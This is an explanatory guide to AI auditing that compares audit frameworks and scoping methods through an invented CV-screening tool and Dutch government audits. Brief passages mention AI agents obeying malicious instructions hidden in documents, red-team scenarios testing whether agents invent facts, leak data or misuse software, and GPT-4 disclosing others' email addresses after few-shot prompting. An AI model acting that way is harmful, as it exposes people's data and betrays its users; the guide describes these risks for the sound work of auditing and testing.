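# Designing AI audits: frameworks, and how governance requirements become audit procedures

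## What an AI audit is and why a rule cannot be audited as written

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. It ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. Laws have begun to require such examinations. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the EU's AI Act puts recruitment software in its high-risk class, which must be assessed before sale. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, describes growing calls for outside checks on AI in the United States. It also warns that evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure are still very hard to build.

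Laws, standards and company policies mostly use general words such as "fair", "adequate" or "appropriate", and an auditor cannot compare a test result with a general word. Before anyone measures anything, someone has to work out which facts would count as compliance.

### The parts of an audit

The hiring tool, an invented example, is a program that reads each job applicant's CV and answers to a short questionnaire, scores the applicant from 0 to 100 and ranks all applicants by score. Recruiters look at the list and decide whom to interview. An employer in New York City uses the tool, and the software company that makes it also sells it in the EU.

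*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor obtains objective evidence and judges how far it satisfies the audit criteria. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements of any engagement that gives assurance: a relationship among three parties, an appropriate subject, suitable criteria, enough evidence and a written report.

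Under these definitions, an audit of the hiring tool has seven parts. The auditor is an outside firm. The auditee is the software company, or the New York employer if the audit concerns how that employer uses the tool. The subject is one version of the tool in one setting, because a later version may behave differently. The criteria are the conditions the tool has to meet, and the evidence is anything that helps show whether the tool meets them, such as test results, access logs and interviews with recruiters. The verdict is the auditor's overall conclusion. The reader is anyone who needs that conclusion, such as a rejected applicant, a city inspector or a German employer thinking of buying the tool. Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives these readers, who cannot examine the tool themselves.

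The idea of an AI audit comes from financial auditing. A company's directors prepare its accounts, and its lenders and shareholders cannot check the books themselves. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 therefore required directors to give investors audited statements. Today an independent accountant examines the accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly under the accounting standards. Investors, lenders and regulators rely on that opinion instead of repeating the work, though it does not cover whether the company is a good investment. Without the standards, "fairly" would be as vague as it is in AI policy. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' own audits under the New York law, applies the financial model to AI but acknowledges that AI auditing has no comparable body of agreed standards.

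### Activities that resemble an audit

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found that people often use "audit", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, so those involved expect different things from the same exercise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose stricter definitions, in which evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation, verification determines whether a specific claim is true, and assessment covers both. They define an audit as an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence to give assurance.

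A model evaluation can stop at measurement. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten large language models. One test forced the model to choose between equally good job candidates. Another had the model write reference letters and scored the wording. Guey and colleagues call these tests audits, but they produced scores without any rule for what score a model needed, so no model passed or failed.

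An impact assessment is an open-ended study of whom a system could affect and how. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute separates risk assessment, which comes before launch, from impact evaluation, which looks at the effects afterwards. In a risk assessment, the makers of the hiring tool might find that it could mark down applicants with career gaps, many of them parents or people who have been ill. That finding is useful, but it is a concern rather than a pass or fail result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* separates audits from impact assessments on this basis, because readers of an audit need an outcome they can act on.

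Journalists can investigate AI systems without being invited to. ProPublica, an American news organisation, analysed COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported bias against defendants of colour. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, call this an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* reserves the word for work with formal access to the system, which reporters lack, and adds that such investigations aim to expose faults, while an audit aims to give reassurance where it is justified. This difference in purpose matters more than the choice of word. A reporter can pursue a problem that no commissioned auditor has agreed to look for, but a buyer cannot infer that a product complies from a lack of critical reporting.

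After an audit, an organization may decide to issue a certificate, such as the US Green Building Council's LEED label for buildings. For the hiring tool, a certification body might examine how the software company manages quality and certify that its management meets a standard. The German employer would then know something about how the company runs its work, but would have no direct evidence of whether the tool ranks women lower than men.

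### Kinds of audit

ISO sorts audits by who carries them out. In a first-party or internal audit, the software company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer such as the New York employer examines its supplier. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of both, for example a certification body or a government agency. Internal auditors can get faults repaired before release, but outsiders put little trust in their work, partly because the results rarely leave the company, as Verma and colleagues note. Outsiders trust an external audit more, provided the auditor is independent, but if the audit begins after launch, the tool keeps ranking people during the audit.

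Audits also differ in what they examine. A technical audit tests what the system does. The auditor might feed the hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name and compare the scores. For some systems, an outsider can do this without the maker's cooperation. A process audit examines how the organisation chose its training data, who approved the release, and what happens to complaints. The CV test may show that the tool scores women lower, but not why. A process audit may then discover that the company trained the tool on one employer's mostly male hires and never checked the effect. But a process audit alone can miss bias, since a company with immaculate paperwork can still release a biased tool.

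Audits also differ in who runs the tests. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* defines *direct assessment* as the auditor running the tests, with access to the model or to the people it affects. In *indirect verification*, the auditee runs the tests and hands over the evidence, and the auditor checks the quality of the work. Direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping. Indirect verification saves effort at large companies that already have an internal audit team, but the auditor depends on what the company chose to record. Many audits could mix the two. For example, an auditor of the hiring tool could rerun the CV test and rely on the company's files for the history of the training data.

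### One sentence, two verdicts

Suppose the contract between the software company and the New York employer contains the sentence "the system shall be fair and subject to appropriate oversight". Two competent auditors, Ames and Brandt, examine the hiring tool with the same data. Over the past year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and the tool ranked 300 of the men and 210 of the women high enough for an interview. A panel of experienced recruiters then read all 2,000 applications without seeing the scores and judged 400 men and 280 women qualified. The tool had ranked 240 of these men and 168 of these women high enough for an interview.

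Ames takes "fair" to mean that men and women reach the interview at similar rates. The rates are 30% for men and 21% for women, a ratio of 0.70. The tool therefore fails the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that flags any ratio below 0.80, as the website AI Audits USA explains. Brandt takes "fair" to mean that a qualified woman has the same chance as a qualified man. The tool put forward 240 of 400 qualified men and 168 of 280 qualified women, 60% in both cases, so it passes. Both calculations are correct. Which reading is better depends on facts outside the data, such as whether the panel itself undervalued women's careers, and on what the two companies wanted when they signed.

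Ames and Brandt also interpret the other half of the sentence differently. Ames looks for a recruiter who reads each application before a rejection goes out, and finds none. Brandt finds a committee that reviews the tool's results every quarter and can withdraw the tool, and considers that appropriate. Ames reports a breach of contract, while Brandt reports compliance.

ISO's principles of auditing are meant to let auditors who work independently reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Auditors cannot do this without suitable criteria. In an example from ICAEW, which is not about AI, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by counting complaints the company resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another counts repeat purchases within three months. A company could easily do well on one measure and badly on the other.

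The experiment by Guey and colleagues suggests that real bias tests diverge in the same way. Eight of the ten tests detected gender bias across the models, but their rankings of the models from most to least biased agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The direction of the bias also varied, as answers to forced-choice tests mostly favoured women, while free writing tended to follow traditional stereotypes.

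Noise could explain the disagreement between the tests if the models were too alike to rank, so the researchers added six weaker models. Several tests then gave more consistent results between the two halves of their questions, but the tests still did not agree with one another. The more likely explanation is that they measure different things under the same name. The ranking covered only nine models, because one refused the hiring test, and a study that small could miss weak agreement. Still, it shows that Ames and Brandt could each pick a respectable test and report bias in opposite directions.

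Enforcement of the New York law is a looser parallel. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had flagged one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA. Some of that gap may come from carelessness rather than two readings of the law.

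In established trades, auditors can often use professional judgement to interpret a rule. ISO's definition of a requirement includes expectations that are "generally implied", meaning customary even if unwritten, and ISO allows an auditor to use a statute itself as the criteria. An auditor can check a rule to keep logs for six months almost as written. But there is no settled custom for what makes a ranking of job applicants fair, so an auditor judging fairness has little to rely on except their own views. Tighter drafting would help only up to a point, because no single number would suit every use under a law that covers hiring, exam marking and medical devices.

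### From requirement to verdict

What Ames and Brandt lacked were the steps between the words of the contract and their conclusions. For the oversight half of the sentence, with invented figures, those steps could look like this:

| Link | What it is | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A duty, usually in general words | The tool shall be "subject to appropriate oversight" |
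| Criterion | A condition that evidence can confirm or rule out | A recruiter opens every application before the employer rejects it |
| Procedure | What the auditor does to gather evidence | Draw 200 of last quarter's rejections at random and compare the times in the logs |
| Evidence | What the procedure turns up | A recruiter opened 171 of the applications first; nobody opened the other 29 |
| Finding | The result on one criterion | Not met |
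| Verdict | The conclusion from all the findings | The tool does not comply, although it met the criteria for fairness |

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* defines compliance as satisfying all the criteria, so failing any one of them means non-compliance.

Each missing link causes a different problem. If nobody can trace the criteria back to a requirement, the auditor may test whatever is easy to test, and a pass then doesn't show whether the duty has been met. If there is no criterion, the result is the Ames and Brandt problem. Setting the criterion after the test is nearly as bad, because anyone who has seen the scores can pick a threshold that the tool meets. Bogen therefore advises evaluators to define the acceptable range before they run the test.

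Leaving part of an audit's procedure unwritten can change the result in ways that are harder to notice. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept a language model, the personal records, the threshold and the audit code fixed and changed only how they ran the model. The model predicted from census records who had a job, and it failed the audit if its selection rates for men and women differed by more than 0.05. At full numerical precision, it selected 45% of people and failed, with a gap of 0.0567. In a compressed 8-bit format, of a kind companies commonly use in deployment, it selected 54% and passed, with a gap of 0.0417.

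The audit did not show that the compressed version was fairer, because that version also failed when the researchers made it select as many people as the full-precision version had. Only two of this model's 20 pass-or-fail verdicts changed, both in this one audit, and both results were within sampling error of the limit. Even so, if a report on a result near the limit named only the model and the verdict, the next auditor would be unable to reproduce that verdict.

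Without evidence, a finding only repeats the auditee's claims under the auditor's name. Without separate findings, the software company learns that it failed but not that the 29 unopened applications were the reason, so it does not know what to fix. And if the auditor gives no verdict, the rejected applicant, the city inspector and the German employer each have to weigh the findings themselves, though they know less about the tool than the auditor does.

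## Choosing among the proposed frameworks

Auditors can work from frameworks published by researchers, public auditors and certification companies. A framework sets out what to examine, in what order, and what to report. The frameworks differ mainly in whether the auditor examines one AI system or the whole company behind it, and in where the criteria come from.

### An internal audit before release

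*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an audit that a company's own staff carry out while a product is in development. The audit is called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Its criteria come from the company's own AI principles, such as fairness or privacy.

In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product plan, confirm which principles apply and write down whom the product could harm. They hardly touch the system at this stage. In the mapping stage, they identify and interview the people building it. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a product could fail so that they can test the worst first. Next they collect documents, including a datasheet on the training data and a model card, which describes the model's intended use and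 its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the product team write it.

In the testing stage, the auditors try to provoke the failures on their list and rate each risk as high, mid or low by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The audit ends with a summary report and a file of all the documents, which someone could later use to reconstruct the main decisions.

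Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented clients. A photo-booth company wants a camera that fires when customers smile. The auditors notice that it might not work for autistic people and people from cultures where smiling is more formal, and they suggest training it on more varied faces before launch. The other client wants a tool to screen families for child abuse. A child could die if the tool misses a case, and a false alarm could break up a family, so the company may cancel the project after the audit. The examples make the method easy to follow, but invented clients cannot show whether it finds problems in a real company.

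SMACTR gives auditors access that outsiders rarely get, but it does not settle the disagreement between Ames and Brandt. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a system's results for different groups must be, but they offer no threshold. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. A company whose principles promise only "fairness" could therefore choose a threshold that its product already meets.

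### Three audits for a language model

The maker of a large language model cannot foresee everything customers will build with it. *Auditing large language models* (2023), by Mökander and colleagues, therefore proposes separate audits of the company, the model and the products built on the model. Independent auditors would carry out all three, but different firms could do them because the work requires different skills.

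The governance audit examines the company. Auditors review how it manages development, assemble a dated record of how it made the model, and map who is responsible for what. They need access to staff, internal documents and training data. Their full report usually goes only to the company's directors.

The model audit takes place before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. Auditors test how well it performs, how it handles unexpected inputs, how easily an attacker can extract its training data, and how truthful it is. They need access to the model and its training data, but not to the company's internal processes. They then report on the model's abilities and limits.

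The application audit covers one product. Auditors first check whether its purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended use. Then they study its effects on people, before launch and continuously afterwards. They can often do this with only the product's inputs and outputs. Mökander and colleagues want at least a summary of the results made public.

Suppose the software company rebuilt the hiring tool on another firm's language model, and the model audit found that the model handled German CVs poorly. The application auditor would check whether the software company had addressed this weakness before selling the tool in Germany. The tool's logs would go back to the model's maker, and the governance auditor would check that the maker had a process for using them.

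Auditing at one layer is not enough to address discrimination. A model audit can reveal skewed training data, but only an application audit can determine whether discrimination is unlawful, because that depends on the use and the country. An application auditor, however, can do little about training data that another company collected years earlier.

Mökander and colleagues did not try out the plan, and they leave open who should do the auditing. They also doubt that the available tests measure what their names suggest. One of their examples is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions across 38 subjects. A model that scores well on it may still be unreliable in a specialised field.

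### Outside review with a maturity matrix

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, begin with five requirements for a framework:

1. It covers both the process of building a system and the outcomes.
2. It includes everyone involved, from executives to the people affected, at every stage from the first idea to monitoring after launch.
3. It gives the auditor clear instructions.
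4. It ends in concrete recommendations.
5. Evidence shows that it is usable and effective.

Few existing tools meet the last requirement. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence, not even suggestive evidence, that they worked in practice. They call their method "assurance" because they associate audits with punishment after the fact, but the method fits ISO's definition of an audit.

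The auditor first finds out who fills each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. The auditor then interviews these people, guided by a chart of who was responsible for what at each stage, and also collects data, code, models and documentation.

Then the auditor fills in the maturity matrix, a grid of 41 topics that runs from the system's purpose to the plan for handling harm after launch. The auditor rates process and outcome separately for each topic, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. One topic is whether the system suits the organisation's way of working. The process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and industry-leading if the team has approval for how the system will fit into existing work or change it. The outcome rating depends on whether the system does fit.

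The weakest of these 82 ratings decides the overall grade:

| Ratings | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| The auditor cannot rate a topic for lack of access | 1: inadequate access |
| At least one rating is lagging | 2: falls short of baseline expectations |
| None is lagging, but at least one is basic | 3: meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
| All are intermediate or industry-leading | 4: meets best practice |

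If the hiring tool had 81 industry-leading ratings but no plan for withdrawing it when it caused harm, it would get a 2, the same grade as a tool that was lagging on everything. The buyer would have to read the separate ratings to see the difference. If the auditor applies the rules in order, a company that expected a 2 could withhold a file and get a 1 instead, which means the auditor lacked access, not that the tool failed.

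Two members of the research team tried the framework on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. At a private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool that had labelled business documents and had already been shut down. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. The team also presented the framework to six practitioners in AI assurance, auditing or governance and interviewed them about it.

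The interviews showed that the private firm's leaders had pushed for the labelling tool with little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the staff who were meant to use it, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the public agency, a future user wanted to know how the housing tool would affect people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover in both projects had left gaps in what people knew about early decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can do only one review, an early one may be the most valuable.

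Most of the six practitioners found the framework complete and easy to learn. But one considered it too general, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. Three expected errors, for example because auditors differ in skill and judgement. One practitioner could not imagine any company they had worked with volunteering for a third-party review.

The trial supports the interviews better than it supports the grades. Kim and colleagues designed the matrix partly from what they heard at the private firm, so only the housing tool was a fresh test. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They also collected no data, model results or documentation, so the outcome ratings lacked the evidence they require. Under a strict reading of the grading rules, both systems would have received a 1 for inadequate access. Separate auditors did not rate the same system to see whether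 they agreed. Many levels differ only by words such as "some", "most" and "reasonable", which Ames and Brandt could also interpret differently.

### Public auditors and nine Dutch algorithms

Most countries have a supreme audit institution, which checks the government's spending and performance. The American one, the Government Accountability Office, published an AI framework in 2021 that gives auditors questions and procedures for governance, data, performance and monitoring. The audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a joint guide to auditing machine learning, which includes a catalogue of possible tests. An auditor using either guide chooses the questions that fit the system, examines the agency's records, interviews its staff and, with enough access, tests the model. The auditor usually then publishes a report with recommendations.

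The Netherlands Court of Audit also built its own framework, which it introduced in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). Public debate had intensified after a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues. The framework covers governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, and IT controls such as who can log in, with ethical questions included in all four areas. Auditors answer and score each question to show how far the audited agency has limited each risk.

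In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the framework to nine algorithms used across government. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The three that passed helped to decide who was medically fit to drive, match traffic fines to number plates, and check benefit payments.

Many of the failures had little to do with advanced technology. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The migration directorate and the office responsible for passport photographs had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The passport office also could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The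 two technically complex algorithms, the police system and the photograph checker, both failed, but so did four of the seven simple ones.

The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch) had deliberately picked algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of misuse, so in its full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), it warns against drawing conclusions about the whole government. The responsible state secretary promised to work on the shortcomings with the agencies. The Court found the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with that promise.

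For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and had listed only 5% in the public register of algorithms. They also classified the risk of their own systems, and had an incentive to choose the lowest class because it comes with fewer requirements. The survey figures come from the organisations' own answers, so they show how much remained unexamined but not how many systems were faulty.

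In May 2026 the Court published another audit based on the 2021 framework, in its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*. The audit covered iTrechter, a police system that analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras and flags vehicles whose movements match a profile of criminal behaviour. Officers then decide whether to stop the vehicle. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. But the police had never carried out the legally required data protection assessment. The police team examined in the audit also did not record what became of each alert, so nobody could work out how many led to a result.

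In June 2026 members of parliament asked about bias. The Court replied that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule burdens one group more than others (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). For about half of the profiles examined, the police had also not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data. Bias had been a weak point in a different police system in 2022. The Dutch audits are good evidence that auditors can repeatedly use such a framework to find specific faults, but weaker evidence that agencies then correct them.

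### Certificates for companies and AI agents

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. An auditor from a certification body first reviews the organisation's documents, including its AI policy, its risk assessment and a list of the controls it applies, with reasons for leaving any out. The auditor then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation follows its own documents. The organisation has to resolve serious gaps before it gets a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Accredited certification is recent. Sensiba, an audit firm, dates the first accreditation for this standard by ANAB, an American accreditation body, to September 2024.

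The certificate concerns the organisation, so the auditor need not test how a particular product behaves. The company sets many of its own objectives and risk limits, so two certified companies may tolerate very different amounts of bias. The certificate also does not establish compliance with the AI Act, for which European standards bodies have drafted a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286.

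Many business customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses the supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier includes them, matters such as privacy and availability. A Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over a period, often several months. But a supplier with good controls can still sell an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document.

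AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the company being assessed first chooses which agents to include, usually starting with those that could do the most damage. AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's policies, safeguards and documents, and helps to close them.

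AIUC then attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents to test, for example, whether it invents facts, leaks data or misuses the software it controls. Finally, an accredited audit firm such as Schellman examines the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. The process typically takes four to eight weeks.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and certified companies have to recertify every year. According to Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit*, this is because suppliers constantly change their models and instructions, so a pass from a year ago reveals little about today's agent. Fieldguide, which makes AI software for auditors, announced in May that it had added AIUC-1 to its SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (Fieldguide, 2026).

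The quarterly tests are the main advantage of this combination, because neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires them. Its main weakness is that AIUC helps a company repair its agent, then tests the agent and issues the certificate. Schellman reduces this conflict of interest by assessing companies without advising them, but AIUC still runs the tests. Schellman, Sensiba and Fieldguide each hold the certificate or sell services related to it, so their praise is weak evidence that certified agents cause less harm.

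### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Subject | Source of criteria | Access needed | Output | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMACTR | One product before release | The company's AI principles | Full internal access | Internal report and repair plan | Two invented clients |
| Three-layered audit | A language model, its maker and products built on it | Law, standards, ethical principles and the model's stated uses | Full for the maker, medium for the model, low for products | A report for each layer | None; a proposal |
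| Kim and colleagues' matrix | One system and the team behind it | Best practice in the research literature and the team's experience | Interviews, data, code and documents | Overall grade, 82 ratings and recommendations | Two trials based on interviews; six practitioners |
| Public auditors' guides | A government system and its agency | Law, standards and good practice | Records and staff; sometimes the model | Public report | Dutch audits in 2022 and 2026 |
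| ISO/IEC 42001 audit | An organisation's management of AI | The standard and the organisation's own policies | Documents, records and staff | Certificate | Accredited certification since 2024 |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | A supplier's controls and its AI agents | SOC 2 criteria and the AIUC-1 standard | Records and the working agent | SOC 2 report and certificate | Certificates; accounts from firms with an interest |

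Only the Dutch audits have produced published findings on several working systems over several years. That is a reason to trust the Dutch framework's questions, but it does not make the framework suitable for a private buyer, who lacks a public auditor's access.

### Two frameworks and the hiring tool

Suppose the software company puts a new version of the hiring tool through SMACTR. The company's internal auditors start from its principle that the tool should treat applicants fairly. In interviews they learn about the mostly male training data. They then run last year's applications through the new version and get the same figures as Ames and Brandt.

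The auditors have found the gap between men and women, but the principle does not specify which measure of fairness to use. A manager who wants to launch the tool can choose Brandt's measure, which the tool passes, and the company may release it. The German employer never learns of the dispute because the report stays inside the company.

In the same year, the company applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certification auditor reads the company's procedure for checking bias, which requires women to reach the interview at no less than 0.65 times the rate of men. The auditor picks five past releases and finds a signed check for each, including one that records a ratio of 0.70. The company followed its procedure, so the auditor finds no fault, even though the tool fails the four-fifths rule. If the company had listed that rule among its obligations, the auditor could have challenged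 the limit. The German employer may take the certificate as evidence that the tool is fair.

Neither the SMACTR audit nor the certification audit finds the rejected applications that recruiters in New York never opened, because SMACTR ends before the customer starts using the tool and the certificate covers only the software company. An application audit of the employer could find them, but a second audit of the software company would not.

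### A rule for choosing

The safest rule is to start with the decision that the reader of the audit has to make, and choose a framework that examines what the decision depends on:

- A company deciding whether to release a product can use SMACTR.
- A team that wants an outsider to question a project early on can use the interviews and matrix of Kim and colleagues, but should treat the overall grade with caution.
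- A buyer who wants to know how a supplier manages AI can ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. For an agent that will act inside the buyer's own systems, SOC 2 with AIUC-1 is more informative.
- A public auditor can start from the Dutch framework, which has the best record of use.
- The maker of a language model with many uses can follow the three-layered audit. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give.
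- If a law already prescribes the measurement, as New York's does, a criterion audit against that law is the more direct choice.

If the decision depends on both a product and the people using it, the audit has to cover both, even if that means combining frameworks. The auditor should also check whether the chosen framework supplies pass/fail thresholds. SMACTR, the three-layered audit and the maturity matrix give no numerical threshold for judging whether a ranking of job applicants is fair, so the auditor has to set one before testing begins.

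## Deciding what the audit must cover

An auditor sets the scope of an audit by choosing what to examine and which issues to assess. The auditor could examine the hiring tool's training data, the model that calculates the scores, the whole product, one employer's use of it, or the company that makes it. The issues could include discrimination, accuracy, robustness (whether the tool copes with unusual input), security, privacy, transparency, human oversight, accountability, misuse and effects on society. Auditors could describe both a check of the model's accuracy and a check of the New York employer's human oversight as an audit of the hiring tool, even though the two would share almost no evidence.

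### The object

A narrower audit takes less work but supports a narrower conclusion. Tests of a hiring model, for example, can show whether it ranks men higher than women, but not whether recruiters follow its rankings. To find that out, the auditor has to look at how an employer uses the tool.

Many faults arise where parts meet. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 publications on AI audits that look beyond the model. They found that faults can arise between the components of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between two AI systems. In the hiring tool, an auditor who tested only the scoring model would miss all three kinds of fault. The questionnaire might pass on dates in the wrong order, so that the model sees career gaps that don't exist. A recruiter might read only the first screen of the ranking. If the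 company added another firm's language model to summarise long CVs, that model might leave out part-time jobs.

Aviation auditors test at the level where a fault would occur, so they test the whole system for faults in the whole system. AI evaluators mostly do not follow this practice. Davis and colleagues cite a survey in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. They also criticise a study that claimed to audit systems for detecting melanoma but measured only the models' performance, which does not show whether doctors who use the systems make better diagnoses.

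### Where lists of issues come from

An auditor can work through a published list of issues and record a reason for each one left out. Some lists start from principles. Verma and colleagues set out the seven requirements named by the EU's expert group on AI: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) instead adapts six categories from a report by NIST, the US standards agency, on monitoring after launch. Its list includes operational matters such as logging and uptime.

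Other lists start from past harms. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and identified six mechanisms. The three intentional ones are misuse, attacks on AI systems, and systems designed to harm. The other three are AI failures (such as errors and bias), failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system causes damage because it does not suit its setting.

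One of Hoffmann's cases shows why human oversight needs its own place on the list. A testing organisation used voice recognition to catch people who sat English tests for British visa applicants. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before the organisation declared a test invalid, so an auditor who checked only whether a human reviewed each result would have found nothing wrong. Yet the staff invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government then cancelled visas.

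### The Eticas taxonomy

In July 2026 Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, published a list based on its work on more than fifty systems in twelve sectors. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, sort risks into ten categories and link them to 18 outside laws, standards and research lists:

| Category | What can go wrong | Examples of linked laws and standards |
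|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Some groups get worse results or treatment | AI Act Article 10; IEEE 7003 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | The system exposes personal or confidential data | AI Act Article 10(5); IEEE 7002 |
| Reliability | Outputs are wrong or inconsistent | AI Act Article 15 |
| Governance | Nobody is responsible, or records are missing | AI Act Articles 9, 11 and 17; ISO/IEC 42001 |
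| Security and misuse | Attackers break in, or users do deliberate harm | AI Act Article 15 |
| Environmental impact | The system uses too much energy or other resources | NIST's generative AI profile; OECD principles |
| Transparency and explainability | People cannot learn how a decision came about | AI Act Articles 13 and 86; IEEE 7001 |
| Agentic AI | A program that acts by itself takes harmful steps | AIUC-1; only weak links to the AI Act |
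| Autonomy and agency | People rely on the system too much or lose control of it | Not yet public |
| Organisational readiness | The organisation lacks the skills or leadership to use AI | Not yet public |

The categories divide into 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. An auditor uses the categories to roughly select risks and the subcategories to plan tests, because each subcategory needs one test method. If a risk needs two methods, Eticas splits it. For example, bias and fairness has separate sub-groups for unequal outcomes, which require statistics; stereotyped content, which someone has to read; and bias that builds up over time, which requires long-term monitoring.

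Galdon Clavell and colleagues also separate risks from their causes and from the ways they show up. For the hiring tool, one risk is worse results for disabled applicants. One way it shows up is a questionnaire that blind applicants cannot fill in, and a possible cause is unrepresentative training data. Many lists of risks mix the three, which leaves the auditor unsure what to measure.

Each link to an outside framework has a label showing how close the match is. The subcategory for worse outcomes in protected groups has ten links, nine labelled "close" and one "broad". None is "exact", because a harm is not the same kind of thing as a legal duty to manage data or assess impacts. An auditor can use the links to see which rules an issue touches, but still needs a criterion to establish compliance with Article 10, because a good result on the issue does not prove it.

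The company also checked its list against NIST's twelve risk areas for generative AI. The list covered seven directly and four partly, and had no category for intellectual property. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report this gap instead of claiming a weak match.

An audit that covers only ordinary questions can miss privacy leaks. One worked example uses published results from tests in which an old version of GPT-4 had other people's email addresses in its input. The model never revealed the addresses when asked directly, but it did so in 51% of trials after seeing one example of a model disclosing such data, and in 84% after seeing three.

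Eticas has published only 32 of the 70 subcategories and few of its test methods. Its advice on CV-screening tools is also incomplete. Galdon Clavell and colleagues suggest auditing these tools for bias, privacy, governance and transparency, but they leave out reliability, so the audit would not check whether a tool's scores reflect who is qualified. The risk that recruiters lose real control falls under a category that Eticas has not yet published.

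### Whether missing processes cause most failures

Galdon Clavell and colleagues call governance "the primary failure mode in real incidents". They argue that systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check fairness before launch, not because bias is technically unsolvable. If they are right, an auditor on a small budget should start with the organisation. But they base the claim on their own audit experience and give no counts or citation. They also disclose an interest, since Eticas sells such audits.

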